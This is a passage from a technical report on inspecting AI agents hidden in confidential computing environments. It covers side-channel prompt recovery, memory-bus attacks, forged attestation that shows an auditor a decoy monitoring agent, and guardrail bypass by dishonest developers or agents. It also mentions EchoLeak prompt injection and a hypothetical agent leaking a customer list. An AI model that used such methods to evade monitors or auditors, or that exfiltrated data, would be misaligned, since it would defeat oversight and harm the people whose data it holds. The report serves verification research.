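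This research applies only partly to hidden agents in CVMs. Rahman and Tajdari collected their data on a laptop, a desktop and rented cloud machines, and describe none of these as confidential. When a provider assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the software that takes the readings normally runs inside that machine, so the host would need another source, such as a power meter. If the suspected party owns the hardware, it could falsify the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would then need protections built into the chip.

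An AI agent also uses a finished model rather than training one, so if the owner has declared a service that uses a model, an undeclared agent on the same GPU would produce the same kind of load. Rahman and Tajdari mention an earlier system, WAVE, which distinguished families of model use with 87% to 93% accuracy. But WAVE's measurements added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, and even a correct classification would identify the kind of model, not the task.

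### How memory activity stays visible when the contents are encrypted

Encryption hides the contents of a CVM's memory, but the host can still observe, at two levels of detail, which parts of that memory the CVM is using.

The coarser level is the page, usually 4 kilobytes. On TDX, the host can watch pages by misusing the memory-range blocking that TETD relies on. If the CVM tries to use a blocked page, the processor stops it and reports to the host which page it tried to use. By repeatedly blocking pages, the host can get a list of the pages the CVM used, in order.

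The finer level is the cache line, a 64-byte unit of memory. Each page contains 64 lines. Processors keep copies of recently used lines in caches, and a CVM shares some of these caches with the host. The host can't read a private line, but the time an attempt to read it takes depends on whether the CVM has used that line recently.

In *TDXRay*, accepted by a 2026 security conference, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues combined the two levels in a tool that records a CVM's memory accesses from the host. They tested their methods on three generations of Intel server processor, using CVMs that ran unmodified Linux with one virtual processor and 8 gigabytes of memory and gave the host no help. On all three processors, the timing showed whether the CVM had read a line, written to it or done neither. Because code rarely changes, the host can use this to guess which pages hold code and which hold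 working data.

Aktas and colleagues had already listed several of these possibilities in their 2023 review of TDX, but they had no TDX hardware to test them on.

Intel excludes this kind of observation from TDX's threat model, the list of attacks TDX is supposed to withstand. The blocking function has a legitimate purpose, and sharing caches makes processors faster. Intel has made some attacks harder, for example by denying the host access to the page tables and stopping it from running a CVM one instruction at a time. It leaves the rest to the developers of the software inside the CVM, who can write programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. AMD and Arm take the same position on page and cache activity.

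### Why a tokenizer reveals the user's prompt

The main experiment in *TDXRay* used a language model running in a CVM. A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the user's text into short pieces, called tokens, and looks up each token's number. The text determines which memory locations these lookups access.

The tokenizer that Hornetz and colleagues studied stores its vocabulary in a hash map, a table divided into numbered buckets. A public formula converts a piece of text into a bucket number, and the program checks the entries in that bucket one at a time until it finds a match. In the paper's example, the word "World" leads to bucket 3,642, where the program checks the entries for "Gener" and "thereum" before it reaches "World". Each of these three entries is on a different memory page. A host that knows the layout and sees the program visit those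 pages in that order and then stop can conclude that the user wrote "World".

The host first had to learn where the entries were. Their arrangement within a page is the same for everyone who uses that program and vocabulary, but the pages are scattered unpredictably through the CVM's memory. The researchers located the pages by sending the model their own prompts and watching which pages it used. For Meta's Llama 3.2, 128,256 tokens occupied 2,175 pages, and each page took about ten seconds to find, or six hours in all. The resulting map stays valid until the program restarts.

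Hornetz and colleagues then gave the model 500 questions from a public collection, each only once, and tried to recover them from the trace. The trace also included fragments that the tokenizer had tried along the way, so they used another language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out the question. They scored each result by

similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|),

where P is the original prompt, P′ is the recovered one, the vertical bars give the length in characters, and d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. A 40-character question with two wrong letters would score 95%.

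| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Prompts with a score below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Average time to tokenize a prompt under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

GPT-5 nano may have repaired some errors by guessing the likely question, but a second test suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The researchers invented 500 customer profiles with random personal details and searched the raw trace for those details. They found complete credit card details for 79.2% of the profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Google's Gemma.

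The team ran these experiments on only one of the three processors, with small versions of both models (1 billion parameters each), one tokenizer program and one virtual processor. In both tests, they assumed that the host had already located the tokens. The tool had also worked reliably on a standard encryption benchmark. The paper's abstract describes that test as recovering the secret key, but the experiment recovered only part of the key's first byte.

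### TDXRay as a means of inspection

Hornetz and colleagues set out to show a threat to privacy and didn't try to find hidden agents, so we can only infer from their set-up how well the method would work for an inspector.

Suppose, as a favourable case, that a cloud provider knows the accounting firm's CVM runs Llama 3.2 with this tokenizer, and can submit invoices to it like any other supplier. The provider could locate the tokens in six hours and then read what the agent reads. A prompt that began "log in to the supplier's portal and copy the customer list" would be far better evidence than a busy processor. The program running an agent usually feeds the agent's earlier messages and the results of its actions back to the model as text, so the provider might also see much of the agent's own output. Hornetz and colleagues expect that the reverse step, converting the model's numbers back into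 text, leaks in a similar way, but they haven't tested this.

In the favourable case, the provider must know which tokenizer and vocabulary the CVM uses and be able to send prompts to that same copy of the program. An undeclared agent has no reason to accept prompts from strangers. If the agent shared the declared service's copy of the tokenizer, the provider could follow both. If it ran a second copy, the vocabulary entries would be on other pages, and the provider would see activity there that its map couldn't help it interpret. An agent that relied on a model outside the CVM might have no tokenizer inside it.

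The method also covers only work on the main processor, so the trace doesn't include a model's calculations when they run on a GPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that prompts would still leak because tokenization usually stays on the main processor, but their tests ran the whole model there. Real services may also handle many users at once on dozens of virtual processors. The users' lookups would overlap in the trace, and the experiment doesn't show how well anyone could separate them.

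Privacy is the most serious objection. Nobody can tell a hidden agent's instructions from a customer's medical question in the trace without reading both, so a provider looking for one bad agent would have to read everyone's prompts. SGX-Bouncer, which monitored enclaves for signs of attack, raised the same concern, but it looked for suspicious patterns and didn't have to reconstruct anyone's text.

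Such a trace would be of little use to an outside auditor, because it comes from the host, the hardware doesn't sign it, and a dishonest provider could invent one. The CVM's software might also notice the inspection. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a monitor in the CVM could look for an unusual rise in page faults and cache misses, which would warn either an honest owner or a hostile program that the host was prying.

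### Identifying other programs from outside

Researchers have found similar leaks on AMD's processors. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that records page and cache activity on SEV-SNP. The toolkit can also use ciphertext and performance counters, which count processor events such as cache misses. SEV-SNP always encrypts the same content at a given address to the same ciphertext, so a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when an earlier value returns. Six of the seven SNPeek researchers also worked on TDXRay, so the two studies are not fully independent.

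SNPeek assumes that the observer has the program. Before the CVM starts, the observer runs a copy on its own machine, feeds it known inputs and trains a statistical model to link inputs with traces. It can do this because the software is open to inspection so that users can check its measurement. An inspector could do the same with a declared program, then look for CVMs whose traces don't fit. To recognise an undeclared program, the inspector would need to have guessed in advance what it might be.

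They also propose a stricter way to judge success than accuracy. They subtract the success rate of an observer who ignores the trace and always picks the likeliest answer:

advantage = Pr(correct guess with the trace) − Pr(correct guess without it).

If one confidential virtual machine (CVM) in a hundred runs an undeclared agent, an inspector who declares every CVM clean is right 99% of the time. A detector with 99% accuracy would therefore have no advantage over that inspector in accuracy.

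In one of their tests, on a service that runs customers' own small programs in a CVM, a program passed data to a cooperating hypervisor through its pattern of memory use, at 497 kilobits per second or more. At that speed, a 10-megabyte customer list would leak in less than three minutes without appearing in the network records. An auditor who relies on those records therefore has to trust that the host is not receiving the data.

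*CounterSEVeillance* (2025) identifies 228 types of performance counter event that a hypervisor could count while an SEV-SNP machine was running, and uses them to follow a program instruction by instruction on fully patched systems. In principle, a host could use a record this detailed to identify a program by the path it takes through its code. The attack's purpose, however, was to extract secrets from programs the attacker already knew.

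There is less evidence that a host can recognise an unknown program. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes an attack that recovers code written in WebAssembly, a portable program format, from SEV-SNP machines. The paper assumes that the attacker can tell which WebAssembly runtime the CVM uses, and cites earlier research in which observers could often identify applications in TEEs from side channels. A host could therefore plausibly recognise a well-known program. The software around an AI agent is often widely used, but recognising it would not reveal the agent's task.

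A language model on the main processor might be fairly easy to recognise without a reference copy. To produce each token, most models work through nearly all of their parameters in a fixed order. The host would see the CVM read the same gigabytes of unchanging pages once per token, which few ordinary programs do. This is an inference. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, describes the sequence of accesses as predictable but finds no systematic study of side channels specific to language models in TEEs.

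Someone who can see only the network traffic can also learn limited information, such as the topic of a conversation. Hornetz and colleagues cite a study by Carlini and Nasr, who found this by measuring how long a language model took to respond.

### Defences that protect users and blind the inspector

A data-oblivious program makes memory accesses that look the same whatever data it processes. A simple way to look up a word obliviously is to read every entry in the dictionary each time. More efficient methods read far less and use shuffling and dummy accesses to hide which entry the program looked up.

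Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in an existing data-oblivious map and compared its speed with that of an ordinary map, using 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia. The oblivious map was 52 to 369 times slower per token, but each token still took only microseconds. At 5 microseconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take 5 milliseconds, far less than the model takes to answer. They ran the test on a desktop processor, not in a CVM, and they expect very long prompts to need a more efficient design.

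Every entry in the map must also have the same maximum length, and a shorter limit excludes some tokens. In a large sample of Wikipedia text, a 16-byte limit excluded 0.045% of the tokens, and an 8-byte limit excluded about 10%.

With this tokenizer, the host can no longer tell which entries the program looked up, so it can't read a customer's prompt or a hidden agent's instructions. Any defence that fully protects users' text from the host will also hide an agent's instructions, because an inspector and a snooping host use the same trace. A provider could ask its customers to use an ordinary tokenizer so that it could inspect them, but this would also let it read their users' prompts. An owner with something to hide could adopt the oblivious tokenizer and truthfully say that it protects privacy.

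With the defence in place, the host can still see how long the CVM worked, roughly how many lookups it made, and how much power and network capacity it used. These broader signals reveal much less about users, and correspondingly little about what an agent is doing.

Zhang and colleagues found that even a carefully written oblivious scheme could leak on SEV-SNP, because the host could compare ciphertexts. AMD's newer processors have features intended to hide the ciphertext and the performance counters from the host, but KVM, the standard Linux hypervisor, didn't yet support either when the team wrote.

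The processor makers don't regard any of this as a flaw they need to fix. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement with the same name as the paper, describes the method as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and tells developers to counter it in their own software. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says the techniques are already known and documented, fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and reveal no new vulnerability in AMD's products. AMD's *SNPeek* says much the same about the earlier toolkit. Page and cache activity will therefore probably remain visible to an inspector on current processors, but its usefulness depends on how the owner writes the software.

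Hornetz and colleagues propose changing the hardware so that a CVM's owner can switch off memory-range blocking and a host's read attempts no longer reveal what is in the cache. These changes would protect users of every program, including those whose developers don't know about oblivious tokenizers. The changes could also interfere with cooperative inspection, since TETD would not work without the blocking.

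## Reading the memory bus, and what forged attestation does to inspection

A host that watches a CVM's pages and cache lines learns only what it can measure through the processor. The owner of the building can bypass the processor by attaching a device to the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and the memory modules. The usual device is an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used cheap interposers to defeat the protection of Intel's and AMD's server TEEs. Some also extracted the keys that make attestation trustworthy, which is a bigger problem for inspectors than anything an interposer reveals directly.

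### What an interposer can record

The processor encrypts a TEE's data before it leaves the chip, so an interposer captures that data only as ciphertext. But the memory module needs an address to store the data, so addresses cross the bus unencrypted. An interposer can therefore log the time of each transfer, whether it was a read or a write, its physical address and the encrypted contents.

The addresses alone can reveal a lot. Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used them to work out an enclave's memory-access pattern in fine detail. But the log misses many requests, because the processor serves them from its caches and they never reach the bus. Lee and colleagues also note that the processor tends to hold changed data in a cache until it needs the space, so the time of a write on the bus doesn't show when the program made the change.

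### Why repeated ciphertext reveals change but not content

The memory encryption in server TEEs is deterministic, meaning that the ciphertext depends only on the key K, the physical address a and the value v:

C = E(K, a, v).

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. In this toy example, the observer can see every column except the value.

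| Step | Address | Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | QX |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | LM |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | QX |
| 4 | 200 | 5 | RB |

The observer can tell that the value at address 100 changed and then changed back, but not that it was 5. They also can't tell that address 200 now holds the same number, because the same number produces a different ciphertext at a different address.

Repeated ciphertext can reveal content when there are only a few possible values. Suppose the observer knows that address 100 always holds a digit and learns from another source which ciphertext stands for each digit. The observer can then read every later value at that address. Secret keys can leak this way because some cryptographic software repeatedly picks from a small table while it uses the key. An AI agent's instructions are much harder to recover, because there are enormously many possible passages,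 even short ones, and the program may store each new passage at a different address.

The original SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness because it varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

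### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, two teams disclosed attacks on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two generations now in use. One of the attacks, WireTap, extracted an SGX attestation key using a passive interposer, which reads memory traffic without changing it. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the hardware cost below $1,000 and the time below 45 minutes. The WireTap team used the key to forge an attestation report and join the test network of a blockchain project, which then sent them a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

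Battering RAM used an active interposer, which interferes with the traffic, to redirect protected addresses to memory the attacker controlled. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the device cost less than 50 euros. According to Intel, the attack let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. It also affected AMD's SEV-SNP. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say that WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity.

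In TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang and colleagues extended passive listening on the memory bus to DDR5, the newer generation of memory. Earlier work had put the cost of recording a memory bus at about $170,000, but they did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon system and an AMD Zen 5 system. They also needed control of the host's operating system, which a data centre's operator already has.

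On the Intel machine, the team extracted the key that all SGX and TDX attestation on that processor depends on. A single signing operation leaked enough to recover a key. The team could then sign any SGX or TDX report for software running on an unprotected computer. The Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", so a customer who checked that its firmware was current would have found nothing wrong.

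On the AMD machine, they showed that ciphertext hiding, which withholds ciphertext from the hypervisor, has no effect on a probe attached to the bus. They extracted a signing key from a standard cryptographic library running in a CVM. That key belonged to the software in the CVM, and they don't report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, draws the same distinction, noting that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

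### DDRop and the missing guarantee of freshness

Successful decryption doesn't show that the data in memory is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploited this with the first active interposer for DDR5, built from $159 worth of parts. The interposer discards selected writes, so the old data stays in memory and still decrypts properly.

On TDX, the team used this to switch another party's running CVM into debug mode. They copied its memory in readable form, then restored the original state so that the CVM kept running with its attestation status unchanged. They also made their own CVM report the launch measurement of a different, trusted program. Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode, which detects some memory tampering, would prevent the debug-mode attack but not the forged measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential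 computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

### How much a data centre's owner could learn about an agent

The owner of a data centre has all the physical access these attacks require. Suppose the cloud provider that hosts the accounting firm's invoice-sorting agent fits a passive interposer and records the bus for a night. Intel enables SGX or TDX only on machines with at least eight memory modules, which have 16 channels in total. Chuang and colleagues' equipment could observe only one channel. If the CVM's data is spread evenly across the channels, the provider would capture about 6% of the traffic with that equipment.

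The provider could still see which regions of memory the CVM rewrites constantly and which never change, and might recognise a language model running on the main processor from that pattern. But it couldn't identify the model by comparing the ciphertext with a published copy, because the key and the addresses differ. If the model ran on a GPU, its parameters would be in the GPU's own memory, which is not on this bus. The recording wouldn't show in either case whether the agent was sorting invoices or copying the customer list.

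In principle, the provider could use the address pattern to recover prompts, as Hornetz and colleagues did with TDXRay. But they worked entirely in software, and their method also detected accesses that never left the processor's caches. The provider would therefore learn little from an interposer that only observes the bus that it couldn't learn from software alone.

DDRop is different because it yields readable memory. In principle, a provider could use it to inspect a customer who refused to cooperate, which the hardware is supposed to prevent. However, it shares the drawbacks of an official debug mode. Fitting the device normally means shutting the server down, which erases the suspect memory. Anything found afterwards would be weak evidence because the provider could have planted it. The provider would also gain access to other customers' memory.

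### How a remote inspector could end up examining a decoy

Forged attestation directly threatens cooperative inspection, because an auditor who reaches a CVM's monitoring agent over a network relies on the attestation report to know what they have connected to.

Suppose an AI company promises an auditor that its AI agent runs in a TDX machine with an approved monitoring agent. The company has extracted the attestation key from one of its own servers. It runs the AI agent on an unprotected server and sets up a decoy program that imitates the monitoring agent. When the auditor sends a random number, the company puts that number and the expected measurement into a report and signs it. The signature is valid and the number is fresh, so the auditor accepts the report. The company can then send the auditor whatever memory contents it chooses. The auditor could give the AI agent an unusual task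 and look for traces of it in the next snapshot, but the company could pass the same task to the decoy.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the main parts of this deception. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have their own TEE and produce their own attestation reports. The team presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection. They did this with two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface to a language model, both of which used dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX machines. The team didn't try to fool a monitoring agent, but an auditor's client that relied on the same kind of report could not detect the forgery.

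00SEVen depends on AMD's attestation. TEE.fail didn't forge that, but other researchers have, using only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, in which a host with malicious start-up firmware stops SEV-SNP from setting up its table of page owners properly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the team could then read and alter CVMs' memory, turn on debug mode after attestation, and forge attestation reports. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for the processor generation the team tested and for earlier ones. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software attack on the same internal routing system, Infinity Fabric, with similar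 results.

A decoy doesn't always require a stolen key. Programs often combine attestation with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, to show that a connection ends inside the attested TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, which tested seven ways of combining the two. None prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks a genuine server but sends its data to another machine. Sakurai argues that such an attack on a well-designed version still requires a secret key from the TEE or the trusted hardware and software beneath it. If so, the practical risk again depends largely on who has physical access.

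### Why Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside the protection their products promise. Intel points to a 2021 publication in which it said that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or the replay of old data. It did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. SC Media reports that both companies took the same view of DDRop.

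Excluding physical attacks is easier to defend when a bank rents servers from a large cloud provider. The provider keeps outsiders away from the machines with guards and locks, and would risk its business by tampering with them. But customers also buy TEEs as protection from the provider, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same point in defence of their work, and list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and demands from law enforcement as possible routes to physical access.

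Intel and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks leaves out the case that matters most for inspection. An AI company that operates its own data centre is the party under inspection, and it is also the party that Intel and AMD trust not to physically attack the hardware.

### Possible fixes in the hardware

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a chip after sale. The cryptographic integrity mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and Intel says it adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But the mode doesn't make repeated values encrypt differently, and DDRop's forged measurement worked despite it.

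*SecDDR*, a 2022 proposal, would have the processor and the memory module agree on a secret key at start-up and use it to authenticate the data passing between them. This would require new memory modules, and an observer could still see the flow of traffic. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, noting that Intel abandoned the more resistant version of SGX partly because of its performance.

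### Checking where a machine is

The hardware can't rule out an interposer, so several organisations have tried to establish whether a machine is somewhere an attacker can't install one. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that attestation doesn't establish this.

Most location checks use an identifier that is unique to each processor. The processor's maker ties the attestation key to this identifier, so a report forged with a stolen key has to include the identifier of the machine the key came from. An inspector who accepts only machines on a list can therefore reject reports forged with keys from machines not on the list.

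| Check | Who vouches for the machine | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud endorsement key | AMD, for registered cloud providers | SEV-SNP |
| Google's host registry | Google | TDX in Google's cloud |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the machine | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a software version of one | CVMs |
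| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Machines the alliance has registered |

Some of these checks are already in use. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, has added Google's registry to its attestation software, which looks up the processor's identifier to check whether the machine belongs to Google. Intel distributes its endorsements with its attestation tools. Sakurai has built a prototype of TEE Anchor, which added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel systems. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which takes longer because getting a report from the physical security chip takes about 550 milliseconds, or 300 for the software version.

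These checks would help an auditor whose suspect rents machines from a trustworthy cloud provider. The suspect couldn't substitute a server of its own, because that server would not be on the provider's list. The checks help much less when the suspect owns the data centre, since it would be vouching for itself. Sakurai's design does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A company could register a server, extract its key and forge reports that carried an acceptable identifier.

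### Witnesses and physical seals

The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to what such an auditor needs, because people outside the organisation verify the machine. Its methods include physical witnessing by members and beacons that show whether anyone has tampered with the machine. zkVerify (2025), a participant, describes a first ceremony at which members attested five machines at two hosting companies, far fewer than the thousands of servers an AI company might use. Sakurai also criticises the procedure as costly.

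A physical seal on a server's case could help an auditor in a similar way. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their interposer takes only minutes to install, so an auditor who visited once a month would probably miss it without a seal. But a seal can't undo an earlier theft, and a stolen key stays useful until somebody revokes it. The auditor would need to be there when the machine was set up and see the owner replace its attestation secrets before the case was closed. Sakurai mentions that an organisation can use the factory reset on SGX machines for a similar purpose at deployment. The auditor would also have to insist on firmware updates, because attacks like Fabricked don't require anyone to open the case.

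Seals and location checks apply only to the machines the auditor has been told about. A company could let the auditor inspect a sealed, genuine server running harmless work, and run the agent on an undeclared server in the next rack. To find that server, the auditor would have to count the machines in the building or compare the building's total power use with what the declared machines need.

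## AI agents that run in trusted execution environments

People have put real AI agents in TEEs, unlike the invented ones in the earlier examples. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the first to 29 October 2024, when an agent called tee_hee_he appeared on X (formerly Twitter). People from Flashbots and Nous Research, an AI company, had built it to have sole control of its X account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

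### An agent whose makers locked themselves out

Other AI accounts were popular at the time, but a person usually held the password and often pasted in the model's text, so followers couldn't tell whether the model or the person had written a post. The makers of tee_hee_he wanted to prove that they had no such control. As they explain in Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, a promise to forget the password would prove nothing, so they had the TEE generate one they never saw.

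1. The makers gave the software, which ran in an Intel TDX machine, the address and password of an email account. The software checked that the account had no recovery options and changed its password to one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to the X account through a browser, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
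3. It obtained an attestation report that included the name of the X account.
4. It obtained an access token from X, which let it post every 30 minutes without using the browser.

The code was public, so anyone could check the report against it and confirm that the software would request one only after taking over the account. The wallet was simpler because the software could generate the wallet's secret key inside the TEE and never send it out.

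The agent's makers could read its posts and code. They couldn't log in to the machine, because the image had no administrator login or remote-access service, and they couldn't post as the agent or delete what it wrote. They could switch the machine off, and they had programmed the agent to print its account credentials in a debug log after seven days so they could recover the account.

The language model behind tee_hee_he ran outside the TEE. The agent sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models, and the makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. OpenRouter or the company running the model could presumably have read the prompts, so an inspector who wanted to know what the agent was working on would have done better to ask the model's provider than the owner of the machine. Either company, if dishonest, could also have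 changed the answers and so decided what the agent posted. X could presumably have suspended the agent's account.

The proof of autonomy also relied on attestation. The agent ran on dstack, the toolkit used to build the two applications in the TEE.fail attack. The TEE.fail team later ran those applications without TEE protection, and they still passed attestation. If the agent's makers had physical access to a machine, they could use a forged attestation report to run the agent unprotected and read its password.

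About ninety minutes after the agent appeared, somebody created a cryptocurrency token called $TEE. Phala says the agent's makers were not responsible. More agents followed. *TEE.CEO*, a post on Flashbots' forum, describes one with two personalities in separate TEEs. One ran in TDX alongside tee_hee_he, and the other ran on an NVIDIA H200 graphics processor with the stated goal of collecting as much private information as possible and provably deleting it. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes a news curator from February 2026, built on the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, and a game in which agents produce a signed proof of every turn. These are promoters' descriptions of their own projects, so they show that people are building such agents but not that the proofs are valid.

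### Why companies use TEEs for agents, and what the host still sees

Most companies have a more ordinary reason to put an agent in a TEE, which is to stop the cloud operator from reading the agent's data or altering the results of its actions. That data includes passwords for other services and the private documents and conversations the agent accumulates. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. Those figures cover all uses, including AI.

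In a fully protected deployment, a CVM on the main processor holds the agent's program, passwords, stored notes and the code that checks its use of tools, such as search engines, databases and payment systems. The model's heavy computation runs on a GPU. On NVIDIA's H100, confidential mode encrypts data before it crosses the connection between the two processors, and the GPU keeps the data in a protected region of its memory. This is meant to prevent the host from reading the model's parameters, intermediate calculations and working record of the conversation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites benchmarks in which confidential mode reduced the GPU's throughput by 4% to 8%, and by less when the GPU handled many requests together.

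The working record needs protecting because it can contain the whole conversation. Using an attack called LeftoverLocals, researchers showed that one customer of a shared GPU could reconstruct another's conversation from data left in the GPU's memory.

Even with both processors protected, the host may learn when the agent used a tool, how many rounds of work a job took, which other agents it contacted and how much data it moved. The host may also recover prompts from the tokenizer's memory accesses, as TDXRay did. Whoever runs an outside tool receives the agent's request in readable form, and the TEE cannot control what they do with it.

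The more serious limitation for the owner is that a TEE will run a misguided agent just as it runs a good one. An agent takes its instructions from text, so a hostile document can redirect it without changing any code. In the 2025 EchoLeak exploit, a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. A TEE would not prevent this kind of attack.

### Monitoring for abuse when nobody can read the prompts

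A company that runs an ordinary AI service can scan its users' prompts for fraud or attempts to build weapons. If it runs the model in a TEE that its own staff can't inspect, it can see only account details and the volume and timing of requests. That may not be enough to tell a fraudster from a novelist who uses the service at similar times.

The company could instead put the check inside the TEE. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes Omega, a system on AMD and NVIDIA hardware that tests each tool call against a written policy before allowing it. Similarly, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, could read every prompt inside the TEE and send out only a warning. The operator would then receive only the logs that the attested code sends. Users would need to examine the code that sends them closely, since a log can contain secrets, as tee_hee_he's did when it released the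 passwords.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. If a private service received 10,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, a classifier with those rates would flag 54 unsafe prompts and 1,089 safe ones, so about 19 in 20 warnings would be false. An ordinary service could have staff read the flagged prompts to find the unsafe ones. A private service that did this would break its promise of privacy, mostly for safe prompts.

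It could count warnings per account instead. If errors are independent, an honest user who sends 100 prompts would get about 11 warnings, and a user whose prompts were all unsafe would get about 54, a difference large enough to act on without reading anything. But a user who hid five unsafe prompts among 95 safe ones would get about 13, too close to 11 to reliably distinguish them from an honest user. A better classifier would catch more of these users, though abusers can also get better at hiding.

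### Proving that a safety check ran

Jin and colleagues were mainly concerned about developers who advertise a safety check, or guardrail, and then skip it. The developer wants to keep the agent's design secret, and the user wants evidence that the guardrail ran.

In their system, the guardrail is part of a public program, the wrapper, which all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The TEE measures the wrapper at launch. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. When a user sends a message x and the agent produces a response r, the wrapper calculates

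d = Hash(x, r)

and obtains an attestation report containing d and the measurement. The user rebuilds the wrapper from its source code, works out what both values should be, and checks the signature. If everything matches, that wrapper handled that message and returned that response.

The team tested this by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report or the text of the response, and the user's check detected the change in all 210 trials. This confirms that the system worked, but none of these attacks was hard to detect.

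The system was built with OpenClaw on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The user has to trust Amazon, whose hypervisor protects the enclave and measures its code. The models ran outside the enclave, through paid services.

| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the response (safety test) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
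| Fact check using web searches | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (factual test) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Jin and colleagues give the average slowdown as 34%, although the four increases in the table average 30%. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave must keep its whole software environment in memory.

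Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. The guardrail makes mistakes, and because its code is public, a dishonest developer can test answers against it until a misleading one gets through. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, for instance by running commands inside the enclave, and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts into the wrapper, which would rule out agents with their own code.

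The report provides only limited evidence about hidden activity. Suppose the accounting firm's agent sorts an invoice correctly but also sends the customer list to a stranger. Its answer about the invoice would pass a content check, so only a guardrail that examined the agent's tool calls might detect the leak. The firm could also run a second copy of the agent on another machine without the wrapper, and this would not affect the first copy's reports.

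### Attesting everything that enters an enclave

Proof-of-Guardrail ties a response to a request, but other data could reach the agent in between. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, presented in February 2026) describes a way to account for every outside input. It builds on the observation that attacks on a program's memory begin when the host passes in something the user didn't expect.

EXIA keeps a running digest of the inputs, much as SEV-SNP's launch measurement does for memory pages. With e(i) for the i-th input and H for a hash function, the new digest is

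E(i) = H( E(i−1), H(e(i)) ).

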